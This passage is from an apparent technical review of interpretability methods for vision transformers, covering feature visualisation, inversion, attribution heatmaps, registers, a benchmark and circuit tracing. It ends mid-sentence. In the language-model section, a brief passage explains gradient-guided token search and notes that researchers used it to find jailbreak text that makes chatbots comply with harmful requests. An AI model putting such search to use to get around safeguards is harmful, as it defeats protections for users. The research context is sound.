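φ* = argmax E[ L(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ], x* = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ*}).

Here F⁻¹ turns waves back into an image, and E averages over random alterations τ. MACO uses only two kinds of alteration, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

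A row of four pixels shows what the constraint does:

```
pixels      wave magnitudes
1 0 0 0     1 1 1 1
0 1 0 0     1 1 1 1
1 0 1 0     2 0 2 0
```

Moving the bright pixel changes only the phases, so an optimiser with all four magnitudes fixed at 1 can turn the first row into the second, but it can't produce the stripes in the third. In a full-sized image, changing the phases can still produce objects of many shapes, because the arrangement of edges depends heavily on phase. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because experiments had found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

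The magnitudes come from photographs, but they are the same for every unit, so they can't make one image look like a dog and another like a car. They can, however, hide a spurious feature, since Fel and colleagues concede that an informative image of one may need an unnatural spectrum. In their tests on FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes, MACO's images raised the class score to about 5.1. Without the random crops, the noise and a mask that fades out unimportant areas, the score reached 11.7, but the images were less natural.

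They also gave the images to six other classifiers and counted how often each named the intended class. For the ViT, the classifiers were correct for about 48 to 84 per cent of images made with MACO and 25 to 62 per cent of those made with the 2017 recipe. For a ResNet, the ranges were 82 to 97 per cent with MACO and 20 to 64 per cent with the 2017 recipe. MACO helped on both, but less on the ViT. All six classifiers were convolutional, so they may have missed features that only the ViT uses.

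### What people could predict from the images

Fel and colleagues then tested 174 people on class units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and chose the one they thought would excite the unit more. One group also saw images synthesised with the 2017 method, two groups saw MACO images, either with or without the fading mask, and a control group saw no synthesised images.

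The 2017 images gave no significant advantage over having no images. With unmasked MACO images, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times those of the control group. Someone who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

The ViT was the hardest network to predict. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 as for the ViT, and 1.4 times as high for VGG16. This comparison pools all four groups, including the people who saw no synthetic images, so it doesn't show that feature visualisation works less well on ViTs. The ViT's responses may have been harder to guess from the photographs. Fel and colleagues also fitted a model in which the benefit of the synthetic images could differ between networks. It described the data about as well as, but no better than, a simpler model with the same benefit for all three.

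### VITAL: matching real photographs

Fixing the magnitudes controls how much fine detail an image contains, but an object part can still appear many times. Maximising a unit's activation often favours this repetition, because a second eye can add to the evidence for "dog". *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead changes the image until its activations inside the network have roughly the same distribution as those of real photographs.

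Suppose a channel has four positions. In the synthetic image its activations are 6, 1, 8 and 5, so the feature appears nearly everywhere. Two reference photographs give 0, 2, 8, 0 and 6, 0, 0, 0. VITAL sorts each photograph's values and averages them by rank:

```
photograph 1, sorted      0  0  2  8
photograph 2, sorted      0  0  0  6
average                   0  0  1  7

synthetic image           6  1  8  5
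target, in rank order     1  0  7  0
```

Synthetic values are matched to targets by rank, so the largest value gets the largest target, the second largest gets the second largest, and so on. The error is the average squared difference, here (25 + 1 + 1 + 25) / 4 = 13. To reduce it, the optimiser mainly has to remove the feature from the first and last positions. The photographs therefore determine how often and how strongly a feature appears, but its position in the synthetic image can differ from its position in any of the photographs.

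For a unit inside the network, VITAL synthesises an image whose activations match those of small crops from the photographs that activate the unit most. If the unit responds to animals' ears, the crops may also contain grass, and matching activations alone would put grass in the image too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which it calculates by working backwards from the unit to find what contributed to its response. For example, a grass channel with activation 6 and relevance 0 adds nothing to the activations that the image has to match.

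Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to choose the class name that best matched each synthetic image. The table gives the percentage CLIP got right, including figures from the supplement to *VITAL*. Plug-In Inversion, an earlier method for synthesising class images, relies on random alterations and doesn't use reference photographs.

| Network | 2017 recipe | MACO | Plug-In Inversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
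|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 17.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L, 16-pixel patches | 1.7 | 3.9 | 15.7 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L, 32-pixel patches | 10.3 | 17.5 | 38.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The three methods that use no reference photographs do badly on almost every network, and whether a network is convolutional or a transformer does not predict how badly they do. All three score highest on the ViT with large patches and poorly on ConvNeXt, which uses convolution throughout. If the older methods depended mainly on convolution, ConvNeXt should have been among the easiest networks to visualise.

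MACO scored lower here than Fel and colleagues' results would suggest, but they used larger images and classifiers trained on ImageNet. Image size evidently matters, since ResNet50 recognised 29 per cent of its own MACO images at 224 pixels and only 2 per cent at 1,024. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

### How much of the picture comes from the photographs?

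For a class unit, VITAL's standard procedure synthesises an image whose activations in several layers match those from 50 photographs of the class. It doesn't use the class score, so the image shows what those layers respond to in such photographs, whether or not the class unit relies on it. Görgün and colleagues also tried adding relevance scores, and the image for agaric, a kind of mushroom, then showed little more than the cap and its colour. They describe the choice as a trade-off between an image that is easy to interpret and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning.

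Görgün and colleagues used ResNet50 to test how the reference photographs affect VITAL's images. CLIP recognised 57.6 per cent of the images made from five references and 66.6 per cent of those made from 50, while 100 references brought no further gain. Photographs from the test set worked almost as well as training images. When 5, 10 and 20 photographs of other classes were added to the references, CLIP's score fell to 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that VITAL doesn't depend on the training images and stays more stable than earlier methods even when some references are wrong.

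These results support the claim about stability, but they don't show how much of each synthetic image comes from the network. In the intruder test, the images became harder to recognise when the reference photographs changed, even though the network stayed the same. ResNet50 itself still recognised over 99 per cent of them, so its own accuracy would not have revealed the problem. For the ViT with small patches, CLIP recognised the synthetic images more often than real photographs. A stricter test would use the same reference photographs with an untrained network. If the images were still recognisable, much of their content would have to come from the photographs.

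DeepInversion synthesises images by matching feature statistics stored in a convolutional network's batch normalisation layers. Standard ViTs have no such layers, so Görgün and colleagues could not use the method on them. *Patch Rebirth* (2025), a method for recovering images from ViTs, gets clearer images by using batch normalisation from a convolutional network. As a result, a viewer can't be sure whether a clear shape comes from the ViT or the convolutional network.

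In a study with 58 participants, people found VITAL's images much easier to interpret than MACO's and gave them about ten times as many high ratings. They also described VITAL's images in words closer to the correct class. But the ratings for units inside the network may have favoured VITAL, because participants judged how well each image resembled the photographs that most activated the unit, and VITAL makes its images by imitating such photographs.

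In a second study, 42 participants predicted how hiding part of a photograph would affect units in ResNet50. For inner units, they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 recipe. VITAL's lead was much smaller than in the ratings. Neither this study nor the reported scores for inner units covered a ViT. Görgün and colleagues found failures even among class images, such as scorpions and water snakes that were not clearly recognisable in the ViT with large patches.

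### Rebuilding a photograph from a layer

Fel and colleagues also used MACO for feature inversion, searching for images that gave the second-to-last layer of a ViT the same activations as chosen photographs. Another approach trains a second network to turn activations back into images. This takes more work at the start, but the trained network then produces each reconstruction in a single pass.

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, made feature inversion more efficient for large transformers. The older approach trains a separate inverse network for every layer of interest, and each network has to reconstruct the pixels. Rathjens and colleagues train one small inverse module per stage, which only has to recover the previous stage's output, and run the modules in sequence to reconstruct the image. If a network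 has four stages of equal size, and each inverse is as large as the part it reverses, the older approach needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 stages' worth of weights and the modular one needs 4.

They applied it to a ViT-Base, a Swin transformer, DeiT III (the same architecture as the ViT, trained differently) and DETR, an object detector that places a transformer on top of a ResNet. The ViT's reconstructions kept fine detail to the end, and when the researchers recoloured an object in a photograph, they kept the new colour too. In DETR's reconstructions, detail faded and colours shifted towards those typical of the object. The difference can't be attributed to the transformer alone, because the models do different tasks and DETR's reconstructions already start to blur in its ResNet.

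From DETR's decoder onwards, the reconstructions had a larger pixel error than the dataset's greyish average image. They still showed recognisable objects, so pixel error is a poor measure of what a layer has kept. However, an inverse module also learns what activations usually look like, and may fill gaps with typical content. Rathjens and colleagues trained several versions of each module and checked that their findings didn't depend on one of them, which rules out accidents of training but not biases that all the versions share.

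Inversion shows what a layer preserves, which may be much more than the network uses. If a ViT's layers preserve most of what is in a photograph, VITAL may also copy details that have no influence on the classification when it matches those layers.

### MLP-Mixer

In Mixer's layers that process each patch separately, a researcher can add up a unit's activation over patches, as in a ViT. That sum isn't defined in the layers that mix patches, because a unit there reads all the positions at once, one channel at a time, and so has one value per channel instead of one per position.

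For these mixing units, the weights can partly take the place of a synthetic image. With 196 patches, a unit in the first mixing layer has 196 incoming weights, which can be displayed as a 14 by 14 grid. "MLP-Mixer" (2021) shows such grids. Some units had weights spread across the whole image and others had weights concentrated in a small region, but the weights in deeper layers had no clear structure. The grids show which parts of the image affect a unit, but not which visual feature it responds to. "Plug-In Inversion" (2021) also presents synthetic class images from similar networks built from multilayer perceptrons, but a class image doesn't show what any single unit inside the network responds to.

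### Language models, where the input comes in steps

Pixel values are discrete, but the steps between them are so small that rounding hardly changes an image. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no such small steps between them. It looks up a vector for each token. Gradient ascent can change these vectors smoothly, but the resulting vectors usually lie between those of real tokens and don't correspond to any text. Replacing them with the vectors of the nearest real tokens can lose most of the unit's activation.

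Researchers can instead use the gradient to decide which replacements to try. If token a has vector E(a), and g is the gradient of the unit's activation h at that position, then replacing a with b gives approximately

h(b) ≈ h(a) + (E(b) − E(a)) · g.

If E(a) = (1, 1) and g = (2, −1), replacing a with a token whose vector is (2, 1) should raise the activation by 2, and replacing it with one whose vector is (1, 3) should lower it by 2. These estimates are often wrong because swapping a whole token is a large step, so the researcher runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the best. Andy Zou and colleagues used this kind of search in 2023 to find text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests.

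Such a search often finds gibberish, much as unconstrained optimisation on images produces noise. In 2024, Ben Thompson, Zygimantas Straznickas and Michael Sklar adapted the search to feature visualisation by rewarding fluency as well as activation. They kept the best prompts for several weightings of the two, so researchers can see how much activation falls as the text becomes more fluent.

Searching for fluent text causes the same problem as photographs do in VITAL. If a unit responds to the word "Paris", the search may return "the mayor of Paris" because the phrase reads well, and a researcher might conclude that the unit detects city officials. This is fairly easy to check in text by deleting one word at a time and seeing whether the activation drops.

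## Do heatmaps that explain a decision still work?

An attribution map is meant to explain one decision about one photograph, whereas a synthetic image describes a unit in general. Grad-CAM, a standard method for convolutional networks, still finds the object when applied to a suitable layer of most of the transformers researchers have compared, though it fails on one design with linear attention. There is much less evidence that the maps accurately show what the model based its decision on.

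### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that average each channel over all positions just before classifying. This is the heatmap derived earlier, which adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight for the class, so that its average is exactly the class score apart from a constant. For the earlier example with two channels, where the score was 1.5, CAM and its successor Grad-CAM give these maps:

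```
channel 1    channel 2    CAM       Grad-CAM,     Grad-CAM,
(weight 2)   (weight -1)            signed        final
4  0         0  0         8   0     2    0        2  0
0  0         0  2         0  -2     0  -0.5       0  0
```

AlexNet and VGG end in fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues replaced these with averaging and retrained the networks. The error rate for the top prediction rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGG and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet, though adding two convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's to 44.9 per cent. GoogLeNet already averaged each channel, but over a coarse 7 by 7 grid. Removing some late layers produced a 14 by 14 grid, which improved object location but made classification slightly less accurate.

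Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by calculating the channel weights from gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)),

where S is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at one position and Z is the number of positions. In the example, raising any activation in channel 1 by 1 raises the channel's average by a quarter and the score by 0.5. The gradient is therefore 0.5 at every position, and so is α₁. For channel 2 it is −0.25. The signed map is the CAM map divided by four, and its values add up to 1.5, the score. The last step replaces negative values with zero, after which the total is 2 and the split is no longer exact. Selvaraju and colleagues found that this step greatly improves localisation. Without it, the error rose from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. However, it also hides evidence against the class.

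Grad-CAM is only an approximation when a network's final layers are fully connected. Suppose the score adds a 2×2 channel's top-left activation and subtracts its bottom-right activation. The four gradients are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which average to zero, so Grad-CAM leaves the channel out of the map, even if a top-left activation of 4 produced the whole score.

To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered parts of 2,510 photographs and compared the resulting changes in the network's score with the heatmaps. Grad-CAM had a higher rank correlation (0.254) than the older methods, CAM (0.208) and guided backpropagation (0.168), but that is still low, and the test was on convolutional networks.

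The maps could still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. This gave the researchers a reason to check the training images, in which 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Counting the men and women would have revealed this imbalance without the maps. After the researchers balanced the images, accuracy on a separate test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

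### What the class token changes

The classifier in a standard ViT takes only the class token as input, so changing a patch's vector after the last block can't affect the score. The patch gradients at that point are all zero, and Grad-CAM returns a blank map. Nishankar and colleagues instead apply Grad-CAM to the normalised vectors that enter the last block, where patches can still influence the class token through attention. This is also the usual setting in a public Grad-CAM library.

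The map is no longer blank, but averaging the gradients now loses information. Suppose two patches both have an activation of 2 in some channel, and the class token takes 90 per cent of its input from the first patch and 10 per cent from the second. If the attention weights stay fixed, the patches contribute 1.8 and 0.2 to the score. Their gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both patches a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The total is right, but the map doesn't show that 90 per cent of it came from the first patch. This can't happen with average pooling, because the gradient is the same at every position.

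Patch vectors in late blocks also contain information from elsewhere in the image. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the final classifier to individual patches, much as Ghiasi and colleagues had done. In a ViT with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier ranked the correct class first for 72 per cent of patches showing the object and 56 per cent of background patches. Blocking attention between patches cut the overall rate from 61 per cent to almost zero. With the object's patches removed from the input, 39 per cent of the background patches still gave the correct class.

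Background patches therefore seem to hold both information copied from the object and clues from the scene. If a heatmap from a late block highlights the grass around a dog, the network may have used the grass as evidence, or it may have stored information about the dog in those patches.

### Attention rollout

The simplest heatmap for a transformer shows the class token's row of the attention table, which records how much the token takes from each patch. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) warns that such a map doesn't necessarily explain the decision, because a patch can receive a lot of attention without mattering for the final class. In later blocks, the patch vectors also mix information from many patches.

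Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with the mixing by following attention through every layer, a method they called attention rollout. They average the attention table A over the heads in each layer and calculate

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I,

where the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which passes each vector on unchanged. They then multiply the tables from all layers together. Suppose that in the first layer patch p takes everything from patch q, while the class token takes everything from itself. In the second layer the class token takes everything from p. The second layer's table alone would give p all the credit. Under rollout, the class token is half itself and half p's vector, which is in turn half p and half q, so each patch gets a quarter.

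Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time to see how much each mattered. Rollout's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for attention in the last layer. The result did not generalise well even to another language model. When they used gradients to measure each word's importance instead, rollout's correlation was 0.54 on the small model and 0.13 on a pretrained sentiment classifier.

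Rollout has a more basic limitation as an explanation of a decision, because its map doesn't depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map is the same whether the user asks about "dog" or "cat". Rollout also ignores the content that attention passes on and everything the feed-forward layers do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how information could spread through attention, not of how the vectors actually change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout is worth keeping because it stays closer than gradient methods to how a ViT routes information to its class token.

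### Dividing the score backwards through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. If inputs of 2 and 1 add up to 3, they receive two thirds and one third of the relevance. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the conservation principle. The paper also notes that some early versions for transformers left out the feed-forward layers.

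Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, identified two operations in a transformer that cause trouble. The first is multiplication in attention, where a weight *a* is multiplied by a value *v* and both depend on the image. The usual rule gives *a* the share (*a* × *v*) / (*a* × *v*) = 1, and gives *v* the same, so both receive the full relevance and the total doubles. The second is addition in the residual connections. If 101 and −100 add to 1, their shares are 101 and −100. The total is correct, but over many layers such numbers can become enormous.

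Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares so that the two inputs divide the incoming total in proportion to their size. Each input gets half in the multiplication example, and the shares become 101/201 and 100/201 in the addition example. This keeps the numbers small, but it gives the −100 a positive share even though it lowered the output.

They then calculate a new table for each block,

Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ R),

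where ∇A is the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to the attention weights, R is their relevance, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. They multiply the tables together, as in rollout, and use the class token's row as the heatmap. Because the gradient depends on the class, "dog" and "cat" can now produce different maps. Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over earlier methods when they compared the maps with object outlines and when they removed parts of the image.

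AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, carries relevance through the attention calculation itself. As Nishankar and colleagues describe it, each product splits its relevance in half, and a linear approximation stands in for the softmax. If zⱼ is the score for patch j and aⱼ the resulting weight, their formula simplifies to

R(zⱼ) = zⱼ (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ Σ R(aₖ)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the first weight has a relevance of 0.5 and the others have none. The first score then receives a relevance of 2 × (0.5 − 0.67 × 0.5) = 0.33 and the second receives −0.12. The negative value makes sense because a higher second score would have drawn attention away from the first patch. A higher third score would have done the same, but the third score receives no relevance because its value is 0. The three scores' relevances add up to 0.21,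 and the remaining 0.29 goes to the constant term of the linear approximation.

A program can do all this in one modified backward pass, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes. But someone has to work out a rule for each operation, and the public AttnLRP software has no rules for shifted windows or linear attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes a version that follows the individual operations recorded by the software running the network, so it needs no separate design for each architecture.

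### Patches used as storage, and registers

Attention maps of large ViTs often have bright spots on empty background. Timothée Darcet and colleagues explained these spots in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In DINOv2, about 2 per cent of the patch vectors became roughly ten times as long as the rest. They tended to appear in uniform areas, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours contain. Simple classifiers trained on these vectors recovered less about the patch's own position and pixels than classifiers trained on ordinary patches, but more about the image as a whole. The network had apparently reused redundant patches to store general information.

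Darcet and colleagues added a few extra learned vectors, called registers, to the sequence during training and discarded them at the output. This removed the long vectors from the patches and made the attention maps smoother. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Nick Jiang, Amil Dravid and colleagues offered a fix for networks that are already trained. They traced the long vectors to a few neurons and moved those neurons' strong activations from the patches to an extra, untrained vector. This cleaned up the attention maps about as well as trained registers did.

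A cleaner heatmap is not necessarily more complete, because the class token can still take information from registers. Registers have no position in the image, so a heatmap over the patches leaves that information out.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons, a benchmark, as a preprint in August 2026. It applies 13 methods to eight networks and the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with an outline of the object. Six methods, including SmoothGrad and VarGrad, use gradients at the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad measures how much it varies between them. Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, use gradients at an inner layer. Rollout and AttnLRP use attention. The other three, Occlusion, RISE and LIME, hide parts of the image and measure the effect.

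The pointing game tests localisation by measuring how often the brightest pixel of a heatmap falls inside a rectangle around the object. These rectangles cover 59 per cent of the image on average, so choosing pixels at random would score about 0.6. A second test measures the share of the heatmap's total brightness that lies within the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18 on this test. Nishankar and colleagues use the outline test as their main measure and keep the pointing game for comparison with earlier work.

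| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | SmoothGrad, pointing | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (plain ViT) | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B (windowed attention) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 (reduced attention) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
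| MaxViT-S (local and grid attention) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 (hybrid) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

On the plain ViT, the methods designed for transformers did not locate objects better than Grad-CAM. Rollout scored 0.64 in the pointing game, barely above chance, and AttnLRP scored 0.83. The comparison may be unfair to AttnLRP, because Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it. A patch with a relevance of −3, which is evidence against the class, then looks more important than a patch with +2. They did not test Chefer and colleagues' method.

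To measure how well rankings transfer, the researchers ranked the methods on each network and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of networks. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

These figures appear to come from the pointing game, which makes them hard to interpret. Eight of the 11 methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 on it, so much of the ranking depends on tiny differences. The benchmark also includes only one convolutional network, so it can't show whether rankings differ just as much between two such networks, such as ResNet-50 and VGG. If they do, a correlation of 0.35 is little evidence about transformers in particular.

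### What the outline scores change

The perfect scores in the pointing game fall to between 0.50 and 0.60 with exact outlines, partly because the maps are coarse. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S end in a 7 by 7 grid, so each Grad-CAM value covers a 32 by 32 pixel square, which is too large to follow the outline of a dog's leg.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent lead came largely from the rectangles, and note that VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks. But Grad-CAM also has the highest score, alone or tied, on five of the eight, including the plain ViT, where it leads VarGrad by 0.56 to 0.40. The outline test does more to weaken the claim that Grad-CAM locates objects precisely than the claim that it is a good choice for a ViT.

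Outline scores have been published for six methods: the two CAM methods and four that use gradients at the pixels. These scores give a rank correlation of about 0.8 between ResNet-50 and the plain ViT, and about zero between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Six methods are too few for a firm estimate, but the correlations suggest that the ranking on ResNet-50 largely holds on a plain ViT and does not hold on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention.

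Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT in both tests. The network has a 7 by 7 grid of features, so a missing feature map isn't the cause. Nishankar and colleagues propose that linear attention spreads information so evenly that the heatmap's peak no longer falls on the object. In 20 images, activation strength varied about half as much across positions in EfficientViT as in Swin. The explanation is plausible, but both linear-attention networks belong to one family, which also differs from Swin in other ways. SmoothGrad scored 0.92 on both networks, so gradients at the pixels still located the object where Grad-CAM could not.

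### Stable maps and faithful maps

The benchmark also measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. Grad-CAM++ had an average sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on the plain ViT. It weights each position by a fraction whose denominator can come close to zero when attention connects all the patches, so a small change in the image can produce a huge change in the heatmap. A repeat on 100 images gave a median of 2.0, with one image at 523, so a few extreme cases dominate the average.

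The evidence against ordinary Grad-CAM is weaker. Its sensitivity on the plain ViT was 1.94 in the main test but 0.27 in a repeat that used different code, which is no worse than its result on ResNet-50. Rollout was the most stable method on the ViT, with a sensitivity of 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat. A blank map would be perfectly stable, which is one reason researchers also check whether heatmaps change when they randomise a network's weights.

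To measure faithfulness, Nishankar and colleagues altered small sets of input values and checked whether the output changed most when the heatmap had marked those values as important. The average correlations between marked importance and change in output all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. A statistical test found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57). Each alteration covered 224 values in an image of 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, so it may have been too small to affect the output much. A second measure of faithfulness separated the methods slightly better, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

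The benchmark's clearest results therefore concern localisation, but a faithful heatmap can highlight areas outside the object. Ghiasi and colleagues found that a ViT could often classify photographs from the background alone. A heatmap that correctly explained such a decision would highlight the background and so fail both localisation tests.

Nishankar and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one random seed, had no people judge the heatmaps, and compared networks ranging from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Differences in size may therefore account for some of the results. For example, the plain gradient scored 0.86 in the pointing game on the smaller of the two EfficientViT versions and 0.66 on the larger.

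### Comparison with FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds*, a 2023 benchmark by Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth, also compares convolutional networks with a plain ViT, but it tests faithfulness more directly. Its images are of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. A researcher can remove the beak, render the bird again and measure how far the class score falls. A faithful heatmap should give the beak an importance that matches this drop. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part changes the image less relative to the training data than covering part of a photograph with a grey square does.

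FunnyBirds provides an independent measure of how much a network relies on each part of a bird, but a network trained to distinguish artificial birds may use simpler cues than one trained on ImageNet. It also includes none of the windowed, hybrid or linear-attention designs. Nishankar and colleagues test those designs on real photographs, but have no independent measure of what the network relied on. They leave FunnyBirds-style tests and self-supervised models such as DINOv2 to future work.

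## Can the wiring between features still be traced?

A heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered, but not how the network combined them. Researchers worked out some of those steps in InceptionV1 by reading its weights. This is much harder in a vision transformer, because attention changes which patches exchange information from image to image. Researchers therefore intervene on the network to measure its connections, or estimate what an intervention would do. These methods came from work on language models and needed considerable changes to work well on images.

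### Reading a connection in a convolutional network

The weights between two convolutional layers have four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues explain in *Visualizing Weights* (2021), choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a small grid that a researcher can display as a picture. For the curve detectors, this is the five-by-five grid described earlier, which is the same at every position and for every image.

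A grid is hard to interpret unless the researcher knows what the two channels detect. Voss and colleagues label each channel with its synthesised image, much as a programmer reverse-engineering software names its variables. A misleading image would therefore lead the researcher to misinterpret the channel's connections too.

Many interesting connections span several layers. To study them, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of successive layers, ignoring the non-linear steps between them, and call the results expanded weights. One channel in InceptionV1 combines many detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights showed that the combination detects an absence of colour in the centre.

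Ignoring the non-linear steps can also hide a connection. Some channels detect a boundary between fine detail and smooth areas, whichever side the detail is on. Let t be the amount of fine detail on the left minus the amount on the right. Suppose one unit computes max(0, t), another computes max(0, −t), and the boundary detector adds them. Its output is 3 whether t is 3 or −3. The expanded weights leave out the step that removes negative values, so they give t − t = 0, as if fine detail had no effect.

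Reading weights is therefore unreliable even in networks without attention, and some researchers now calculate the connections in convolutional networks instead. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) link the neurons of a ResNet50 using a computed sensitivity score.

### Why attention leaves no fixed grid

The difference shows up in the effect of feature a at position j on feature b at position i:

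```
convolution       K(b, a, i - j)
attention head    A(i, j) x M(b, a)
```

In a convolutional layer, the kernel K determines both what the layer combines and where, and it is fixed after training. An attention head splits these roles between two matrices. M, which combines the head's value and output weights, is also fixed and determines how the head turns one feature into another. The attention table A determines where the information comes from, and the network recalculates it for every image.

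Suppose M gives a weight of 2 from "line" to "curve". In one photograph, a patch takes 80 per cent of its input from its left neighbour and 10 per cent from its right, so the effective weights are 1.6 and 0.2. If the percentages are reversed in another photograph, the effective weights are reversed too, so no single grid of weights describes both photographs.

The query and key weights that produce the attention table are also fixed, so a researcher can study which features attend to each other. But the softmax makes each entry depend on all the other patches. With 197 vectors, one head's table has 38,809 entries, and the 144 heads of a ViT-Base produce about 5.6 million entries per image.

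The feed-forward layers do have fixed weights, but superposition makes the weights hard to interpret. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpreting transformers, describes how researchers can rewrite them as virtual weights, which connect learned features.

Virtual weights can still link unrelated features. In the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers, A was (1, 0) and B was (−0.5, 0.87). If one layer writes A and a later layer reads B, the dot product of the two directions gives a virtual weight of −0.5, even if the network doesn't use that connection.

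Some features can still be understood from weights alone. *Circuit Insights* builds on transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. Transcoders separate the part of a connection that depends on the input from the part that doesn't. For features that don't depend on context, the paper's weight-based method matched or outperformed methods that use activations. Attention between patches depends on context by design, so this approach covers only part of a ViT's wiring.

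### Estimating a connection from gradients

The most direct test of a connection is activation patching. A researcher runs the network, replaces one activation with a typical value or with its value for another input, and measures how the output changes. Each test takes a separate run, which is too slow when there are millions of possible connections. Attribution patching estimates the result from gradients instead. For a connection from feature u to a later feature d, the estimate is

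I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where m is the output of interest and u′ is the replacement value.

Suppose d = max(0, 0.5u − 2), and each increase of 1 in d raises the score by 3. If u is 5 and its replacement value is 1, the estimated fall in the score is 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 6. The actual fall is 1.5, because lowering u from 5 to 1 reduces d only from 0.5 to 0. The estimate is four times too large because it applies the gradient at u = 5 to the whole change, but d stops falling once u reaches 4. Averaging the gradient over values of u between 1 and 5 corrects the error in this case, since the gradient of d is 0.5 over a quarter of the range and 0 over the rest. This refinement, called integrated gradients, requires several backward passes instead of one.

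### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies attribution patching to the sparse autoencoder features described earlier. Kim and colleagues replace the residual stream at each layer with its learned features, plus an error term for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, then look for the connections between adjacent layers that matter most for one photograph. The output m is the score for the chosen class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the feature's median activation across the dataset.

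Each pair of features can interact between any two patches. Kim and colleagues add all these effects together, so each pair of features gets one number:

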